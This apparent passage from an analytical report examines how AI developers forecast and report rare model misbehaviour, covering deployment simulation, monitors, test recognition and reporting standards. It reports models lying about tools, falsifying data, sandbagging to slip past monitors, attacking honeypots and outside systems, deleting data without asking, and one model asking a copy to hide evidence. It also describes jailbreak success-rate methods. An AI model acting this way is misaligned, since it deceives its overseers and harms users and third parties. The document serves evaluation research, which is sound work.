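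The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

That sounds good until we compare it with the laziest possible forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies:

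| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulated GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better than the no-change forecast for the first four and worse for the last three. It did better for 11 of all 20, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the study's main hypothesis that simulation would beat the no-change forecast. From the published rates, we calculate that the no-change forecast's median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5, the same as the simulation's.

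Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation probably arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation was about 0.87 for both the simulation and the no-change forecast.

The average score deserves a closer look, because it tells us little about rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the score is

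−[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

and lower is better. This is a sound way to score a single forecast. But when the scores are averaged over behaviours, a threefold underestimate costs about 100 times as much for a behaviour with a rate of 300 in 100,000 as for one with a rate of 3. Fabricated facts, calculator hacking and lying about tools therefore decided most of the result, while extremism hardly counted.

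OpenAI argues that the behaviours whose rates change a lot matter most. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The argument has some merit, but the comparison favours the simulation because it selects the behaviours for which the no-change forecast was wrong by at least 1.5 times, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

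A better argument for simulation is that a no-change forecast can never predict an increase. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. A developer that relied on the old model's rates would have learned of the increase from its users.

### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The behaviour had become three times more common since GPT-5.2, while the forecast implied that it had become six times rarer.

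To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation were perfect, this would reproduce the real rate, so any difference must come from the simulated environment. The difference between replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's then shows the effect of changes in what users asked. The two effects multiply:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate from replaying new conversations) × (rate from replaying new conversations ÷ forecast)

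The environment caused most of the error for calculator hacking and for the other behaviours with large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, since software problems are easier to fix than unpredictable user behaviour. But the real users in this test were talking to a model much like its predecessor. A model with new abilities could change users' requests far more than GPT-5.4 did.

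A developer can look for such faults before release by replaying the old model's conversations using that same model, whose real rates it already knows. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI then compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates. If the simulation misses the same share of cases for both models, the ratio between their simulated rates will still be right. OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer cases of the new model misrepresenting what work it had completed, but it had tested many behaviours without correcting for the number of comparisons.

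### Why forecasts should be frozen

Political scientists learned from a dispute over predicting civil wars how easily a forecast made after the fact can make a method look better than it is. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) reported that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, predicted the outbreak of civil wars far better than well-known logistic regression models.

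Neunhoeffer and Sternberg could not reproduce this result. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* (2019), they traced the problem to the original study's use of cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The study had used a single round of cross-validation to choose the model's settings and to report its performance. Wang (2019) also found errors in the comparison.

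This mistake can be large when events are rare. Suppose 50 versions of a model would each catch 40% of civil wars in the long run, and a researcher tests them all on data with 20 wars. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically catch 13 of the 20, or 65%. If the researcher picks that version and reports its 65%, the 25 percentage points above its long-run rate are due to luck. The same thing happens when a developer adjusts a monitor or a simulation until it matches known outcomes.

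One safeguard is to publish the forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so that nobody can tune the model to match it. ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project, publishes forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. Because the conflict data are public, outsiders can score the forecasts later.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 came close to this standard. According to Williams and colleagues, the team registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

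The team later found two mistakes in the registered figures for the simpler forecasts. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much too inaccurate. Correcting it changed the simulation's average score from better than the no-change forecast's to worse, though neither difference was statistically significant. The other correction strengthened the forecasts from the difficult prompts. The simulation still beat them for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this no longer counts as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

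We know about these mistakes because the researchers published each version of their analysis. If they had published only the final one, nobody could have seen how much one number mattered.

To test a frozen forecast fairly, a developer also needs to keep its measurement method the same. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not compare them fairly with the real rates. It has said it will prioritise such checks. A developer could keep the old grader and software running until it has scored the old forecasts. It would be able to check its forecasts much sooner than a conflict forecaster could, since OpenAI's measurement period for GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release.

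### Simulating agents and their tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions depend on the state of files, websites and other systems, which have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools by writing a plausible response to each command the agent issues. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents. They showed a language-model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. If the two were impossible to tell apart, the judge would pick the simulated one half the time. At first it did so 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database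 of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time.

They had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so the 49.5% may make the simulator look somewhat more realistic than it is. With later models, the judge picked the simulated run about 42% of the time. Even if a judge doesn't notice a difference, the rates of misbehaviour could still be wrong, although the rates from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own runs were close to the real ones.

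For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI's staff began to use the model, the company's monitor recorded increases of a similar size. This success is useful, but the prediction was easier than it seems because some of the replayed runs came from staff already using a nearly finished version of the same model.

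OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged 34 such actions by GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence about use by its own staff, and warns against treating it as a direct measure of how safe the model is when customers use it.

Even within one company, a forecast for one kind of work may be of little use for another. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on very difficult hacking exercises in a test. A simulation built from employees' ordinary coding tasks would contain few such situations, if any.

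### Can models tell that they are in a test?

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning both for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or watched:

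| Sign of test recognition | Real traffic | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The range in the second row covers only alignment tests, because the model never wrote this in tests of its abilities. Ordinary tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations the separate copy mistook for tests seemed to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

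Newer models have more often shown signs of recognising simulated coding tasks as tests. Such signs appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI therefore repeated its comparison of the two models using only tasks in which neither had shown these signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

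That check helps only if a model writes down its suspicions. It also doesn't show which tasks the model recognises. Suppose the agent in the running example recognises 10% of all simulated runs as tests, and never commits sabotage in those. If it recognises them at random, the measured rate will be 90 per million instead of 100, which is a small difference. But a run may look like a test because it offers an easy opportunity for sabotage. If the agent recognises 95% of the runs in which it would otherwise commit sabotage, the measured rate will be 5 per million, even though its overall recognition rate is still about 10%.

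Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (95% interval 0.11% to 0.27%), compared with 36 in 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Its testing period had also lasted only three days.

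Recognising a test can raise a model's measured rate as well as lower it. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited this more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 cases overstate the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was so, and noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

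Because models can recognise tests, a falling rate of misbehaviour doesn't always mean that they have become safer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR argues that conventional tests before release can't show whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

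### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's traffic, so outside evaluators need a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The predicted rates in use were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

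Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could still learn which failures were common and which were rare. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the behaviour could not have appeared in conversations from 2023.

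The forecasts were worst where people's use of AI has changed most. For six behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to keep working in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample offered few chances to misuse a tool. An outsider would do better with recent conversations between people and agents, but no public collection of such conversations has yet been checked against a developer's private data.

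Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for such behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for one of them, concealing uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Perhaps ordinary conversations give some indication of a model's tendency to do serious harm. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as poor refusals and invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall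 scores too. If so, the agreement is no evidence about the rare behaviours that Petri was built to find. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

### Behaviours too rare to forecast

Deployment simulation can't measure very rare behaviours precisely, because even a large replay contains few cases. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of a million messages would contain five cases on average, and finding exactly five would be consistent with true rates from about 1.6 to 11.7 per million.

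The lowest rate that can be detected is higher for unexpected kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind, so Williams and colleagues concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the audited conversations, and the calculation assumes that the audit notices any new kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind that Williams and colleagues knew of, so the audit was tested on just one case. It was also fairly common, which made it easy to catch.

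Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance is a little under 10%, and a grader would still have to recognise the case. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, or using methods for estimating probabilities too small to observe. They add that even these would fail if the danger came from an ability that the old conversations never called on. Records of how people used the last model can't show what they will do with a new model that can, for the first time, carry out a cyberattack unaided, so a developer still needs tests designed to provoke the behaviour.

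## What should an evaluation report state?

Readers can interpret a failure rate only if the developer also publishes details of the test. A reported rate of 0.0% could come from 50 trials or 50,000, and the prompts could have been written to provoke failures or drawn from real traffic. The grader may also have missed half of the failures. A rate of misbehaviour and a monitor's detection rate need different details, so each has its own list below.

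### How often the model misbehaves

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The written rule for the behaviour, with borderline examples | Counting borderline cases can make the rate ten times higher |
| The severity of the cases | A single rate can mix exaggerated claims with deleted data |
| The trial unit | The same events can be 1 in 250 users or 1 in 250,000 actions |
| The exact numbers of failures and trials, in that unit | "0.0%" could mean 0 of 50 or 4 of 10,000 |
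| How the evaluator selected the cases | The failure rate in a stress test is not a prevalence |
| The number of prompts, and of answers to each | Repeated answers to one prompt add less information than new prompts |
| An interval and the method behind it | Even a clean result leaves a range of possible rates |
| The grader's sensitivity and false positive rate on this model's outputs | When failures are rare, most apparent ones can be grading mistakes |
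| The result of a positive control | A test that never finds the behaviour can't show that it is absent |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | The model may behave differently in real use |
| The expected number of cases at the planned scale of use | One in 10,000 sounds small, but it means 100 cases in a million runs |

A report should give an upper limit alongside the expected number of cases. If an evaluator finds one case of sabotage in 10,000 representative runs, the best estimate for a million runs is 100 cases, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 560. If the runs come from a stress test, this calculation works only for prompts like those in the test, and evaluators seldom know how many such prompts users will send.

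The selection method matters because public test prompts look little like ordinary requests. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Without an assumption linking test prompts to real queries, finding no failures on the test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur adds that the comparison covers only ordinary users. The test prompts may be much closer to what attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

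When a developer samples several answers to each prompt, the report should state how many of those answers were harmful. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which is 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual answers. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, that rate could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

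Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents included the information needed to work out how strongly the trials depended on each other.

### How well the monitor works

| What to state | Why it matters |
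|---|---|
| What counts as a catch | A flag helps only if it blocks the action or a reviewer recognises the problem |
| The threshold in use, and when the company chose it | A threshold picked on the test cases will usually do worse on new ones |
| The numbers of catches, misses, false alarms and harmless cases left alone | Readers can calculate every other measure from these four |
| Where the dangerous cases came from | Sensitivity to planted cases may not carry over to real ones |
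| Where the harmless cases came from | The false positive rate can be several times higher on difficult cases |
| Sensitivity at each level of severity | A good average can hide misses of the worst cases |
| How many unflagged cases people read, and what they found | Alarms alone reveal nothing about misses |
| Precision over a range of assumed prevalences | One figure for precision depends on a guess |
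| Expected alarms at the planned scale, and how many people can review | Excess alarms can push real cases out of the queue |

### Two misleading sentences, rewritten

"No harmful outputs in 520 tests" may be true, but it gives no idea of what the test could have missed. Here is a full version, with invented details:

> Evaluators sent the model 520 requests for help with making a chemical weapon, once each, and found no harmful answers. They made the requests by writing 26 versions of each of 20 templates. They designed the requests to provoke failures, so the result does not show how often the model gives such help in ordinary use. If all 520 results are independent, the failure rate on requests like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. If only the 20 templates count as separate trials, the limit is 13.9%. The grader recognised 45 of 50 known harmful answers, and correcting for this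 miss rate raises the 0.57% limit to about 0.64%. A copy of the model trained to comply gave harmful answers to 430 of the same requests. At the 0.64% limit, 10,000 similar requests would produce an average of 64 harmful answers, any of which could contribute to many deaths.

"The monitor is 99% accurate" is true of the monitor in the running example. A fuller version would be:

> At the threshold the company uses, the monitor flagged 180 of 200 planted sabotage runs (90%, 95% interval 85% to 93%). It also flagged 1,000 of 100,000 harmless runs drawn at random from real traffic (1%, 95% interval 0.94% to 1.06%). Nobody knows how common sabotage is. If it occurs in one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce about 10,100 alarms, 90 of them real, and the monitor would miss 10 sabotage runs. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, there would be about 10,900 alarms, 900 of them real, and 100 misses.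 These figures assume that the monitor catches real sabotage as often as the planted kind. Its sensitivity to other kinds of sabotage is unknown.

These statements are too long for a headline, but they can be shortened without misleading readers. The first could become "no harmful answers to 520 test requests, but even if every request counts as a separate trial, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 174". The second could become "the monitor catches about 90% of planted sabotage, but if one run in 10,000 contains sabotage, about 99% of its alarms will be false".

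### What medicine's checklist adds

Since 2003, medical researchers have had a standard list of what to report in studies of diagnostic tests. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. Studies of this kind compare the test with a "reference standard", the best available way of finding out who has the disease. For an AI monitor, the reference standard would usually be careful review by experts.

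Much of the second list above has a counterpart in STARD, including the threshold, the full table of results and the severity of the cases. STARD also covers some details that AI developers could easily overlook:

- **Who knew what.** Researchers state whether the people applying the reference standard had seen the test result. A reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged a run may be readier to call it sabotage, which would make the monitor look more precise than it is.
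- **Unclear and missing results.** If a safety filter blocks 100 of 520 prompts before the model answers, the model has passed 420 trials, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.57% to 0.71%.
- **The path of every case.** A diagram shows how many people were eligible, how many took the test and how many dropped out. For a monitor, it would show how many runs had complete logs, set off an alarm and reached a reviewer.
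- **Plans made in advance.** Researchers give the intended sample size and the reason for it, say which thresholds they fixed beforehand, and state where readers can find the study's registration and protocol.

Kaur's template has 22 fields and is meant for a different situation, a red-team test that finds no failures. Developers would fill it in once for each model and category of harm. It includes several things that STARD lacks, such as the trial unit, the correlation between related prompts, and how often the procedure succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models. Another field is for the strongest claim that the test supports. When that is only an upper limit on the failure rate, Kaur wants developers to state the limit instead of reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. If no affordable test could be large enough, the developer should say so and describe the other evidence it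 relies on.

Kaur's template has no field for the grader's error rates, which is a serious omission for rare behaviours. STARD is better on this point because it requires a description of the reference standard and the reasons for choosing it. Neither includes the expected number of cases at the planned scale of use. Evaluators can use Kaur's fields for the model's failure rate and STARD's for the monitor.

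*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another template, which McCaslin and colleagues (2025) developed with experts from governments, civil society and AI companies for tests of dangerous capabilities. STARD now has an extension for AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the extension emphasises where the data came from, how people labelled them, and whether anyone tested the system on outside data.

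### What current system cards include

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra contains far more detail than the documents in Kaur's review. The table compares three of its results. The first is the count of serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI labels "severity 3", in replayed staff coding tasks. The second comes from a test in which OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and planted a "honeypot", a vulnerable service outside the assigned target that the model could attack to cheat. The third comes from Apollo Research's data-falsification test.

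| Item in the card's text | Severity 3 actions | Honeypot attacks | Falsified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for GPT-6 Astra | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks | 0% | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 flags in 54,218 tasks | 55.4% | 36 of 100 runs |
| Definition of the behaviour | Yes, with examples | Yes | Brief |
| Exact counts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selection of cases | Real staff tasks | Hardest problems | Invented scenario |
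| Interval | No | No | No |
| Grader's error rates | No | No | No |
| Signs of test recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes, across Apollo's tests |
| Expected cases in use | No | No | No |

Readers can calculate the missing interval for severity 3 actions from the counts. It runs from about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and from 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the conclusion could change depending on the error rates of the monitor that labelled the actions, which readers have no way to calculate. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and elsewhere in the card it reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severity 3 actions but only 45% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, and the improvement would almost disappear.

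A drop that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognise them without reading the reasoning. But the card's text doesn't give the sensitivity for each model on this kind of traffic, so readers can't rule out such a drop.

The honeypot result includes a positive control but not the number of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.4% attack rate shows that the test can elicit attacks from a model inclined to make them. Astra's rate was zero, but the upper limit on its true rate could be 3% if there were 100 trials or 0.3% if there were 1,000. OpenAI does warn that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

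The same problem affects a table of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, where Astra scores 0.0% for destructive actions. The table doesn't give the number of trials, though readers can sometimes infer a minimum. Another entry is 0.2%, and a simple share can round to 0.2% only if there were more than 400 trials. If Astra's zeros also came from about 400 trials, the true rates could still be as high as about 0.75%. The card is also inconsistent in how it reports outside evaluators' results. It gives exact counts for the UK AI Security Institute's test of attacks on outside software, but its text reports only that the institute found "no instances" of Astra sabotaging safety research, without giving the number of attempts. Stating the number of trials matters most when the result is zero, because that number is then the only evidence of how rare the behaviour is.

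Severity levels are one of the card's best features. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at severity 1 or 2, the levels for minor faults such as overstating success. A combined rate of nearly 14% would have hidden the serious cases. OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged no tasks at severity 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the 54,218 tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the upper limit on the rate of such actions would be about one in 18,000 tasks.

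The card's main summary of detection is g-mean², the product of sensitivity and specificity. This score suits OpenAI's purpose of comparing how easy different models are to monitor, but it barely changes across the low false positive rates that matter for rare behaviours. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would score 0.891 with a false positive rate of 1% and 0.900 with a rate of 0.01%, although it would raise a hundred times as many false alarms at the higher rate.

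OpenAI reports sensitivity separately for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When Astra was told to sandbag undetected on 50 coding tasks, with three attempts at each, the first layer of OpenAI's working monitor flagged 2.1% of the cases. The caption describes the sample and the type of interval, which is good practice. OpenAI also leaves out some results based on fewer than three positive cases. Three is still very few, since a monitor that caught all three could have a true sensitivity as low as 37%.

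The summaries of Anthropic's recent system cards express the overall risk in words. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recalls that it had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk". In September, it put the catastrophic risk from the misalignment of Claude Fable 5.1 at low rather than very low. A reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Words are reasonable for a judgement that combines many kinds of evidence, and they avoid inventing a number, but Anthropic could attach a rough range to each term.

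Reports on monitoring also vary between companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checked the latest publications from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against five indicators. It found that OpenAI was the first developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much monitoring improves when the monitor can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI did so in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

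A report should also name the grader. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic card, points out that the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family. If they share its blind spots, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing one company's figures with another's is often a mistake, even when both are called "attack success rate". They say the comparison is valid only if the underlying quantities make sense to compare and each study measures its quantity accurately.

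They found that a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 model violated the first condition. The methods had success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second generated a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one.

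Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, using a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

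The second condition fails when the prompts or the judge are poor. The same 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Of the ten in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, with seven borderline and two harmless. They also show how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different. If attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, the measured success rates can still be 46% and 60%, because the judge makes more false positives on one model and misses more successes on the other.

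One comparison in the Astra card mostly avoids these problems. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same 1,810 attacks. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Readers can compare these two figures if Gray Swan judged both models equally well, but they can't compare either with another company's rate for single attempts. Gray Swan also estimated the rates for one and ten attempts, which help show whether the successes are spread widely or come from a few weak scenarios.

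For comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend first defining the quantity to be measured and reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method. They do not object to attacks whose purpose is to find examples of failure. A single real example proves that a failure is possible, whatever the success rate.

### What official guidance covers

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend that evaluators use an explicit statistical model for benchmark results. Such a model can estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in the scores. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the aim is to correct evaluations that leave their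 assumptions unstated, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty.

That advice supports the items above on trial units, repeated answers and intervals, although a test with no failures provides little information for fitting such a model.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft set of practices for testing language models and agents that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST describes the practices as preliminary, and they are voluntary. NIST also held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring models already in use, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). Developers therefore can't yet rely on a settled official method for measuring rare misbehaviour in real traffic.

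### Reasons to publish less

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Test prompts about weapons could be dangerous, and a list of the attacks a monitor misses would help attackers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outsiders working inside AI companies, describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A summary with a standard rating could help readers compare companies if the reviews were similar enough. For rare behaviours, a company could share the prompts and the monitor's weak points with such reviewers and publish the counts. Reporting that a behaviour occurred zero times in 400 trials, for example, would probably not help an attacker.

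A second worry is that an interval can suggest false precision. An interval of 0.04% to 0.09% covers only sampling error, and a fall in the monitor's sensitivity could matter more. The developer can repeat the calculation under less favourable assumptions and publish the range of results, as in the first rewritten sentence. Leaving out the interval would not help, because 0.063% alone looks even more exact.

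A stronger objection is the work needed to fill in the template. Kaur argues that developers already have the data for it when they run a test. They do have the counts, the trial unit and the selection method, but not a grader's false positive rate, which can take tens of thousands of labelled harmless cases to measure, or a positive control, which may require training another model.

Long checklists also tend to go unfinished. After STARD first appeared, studies reported only 1.4 more of its items on average. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists the length of STARD's AI extension as a possible barrier to its use. A developer short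 of time could report the easiest items for every result and write "not measured" beside the others, which would at least show readers what is missing.

The most troubling objection is that developers may train models to do well on the published numbers. Astra's fall from 55.4% to zero on the honeypot test drew this criticism. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as not encouraged that specific misbehaviours had dropped to about zero. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the much smaller improvement in realistic settings suggests "whack-a-mole" training, which removes particular failures without fixing their cause.

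The evidence for this is mixed. Serious flags in simulated coding tasks fell by only about half. Minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, so the critique is wrong to say they were almost equally common in both models. In the workplace tests, the overall rate of misbehaviour fell from 8.0% to 3.0% with OpenAI's usual safety instructions and from 18.8% to 3.4% without them. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the honeypot test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It also created two of its tests only after Astra's training had finished. Attempts to get around a blocked command fell from 5% to zero in one, and attempts to get around warnings fell from 64% to 19% in the other. Training on the tests themselves can't easily explain these results, but a model that had learned to recognise tests in general could also produce them.

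A developer can train against its own private tests, so withholding the rates would not remove the temptation to do so. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret and control access to them. A developer can also report when it wrote each test and whether it used anything similar in training, as OpenAI did for several of Astra's tests.
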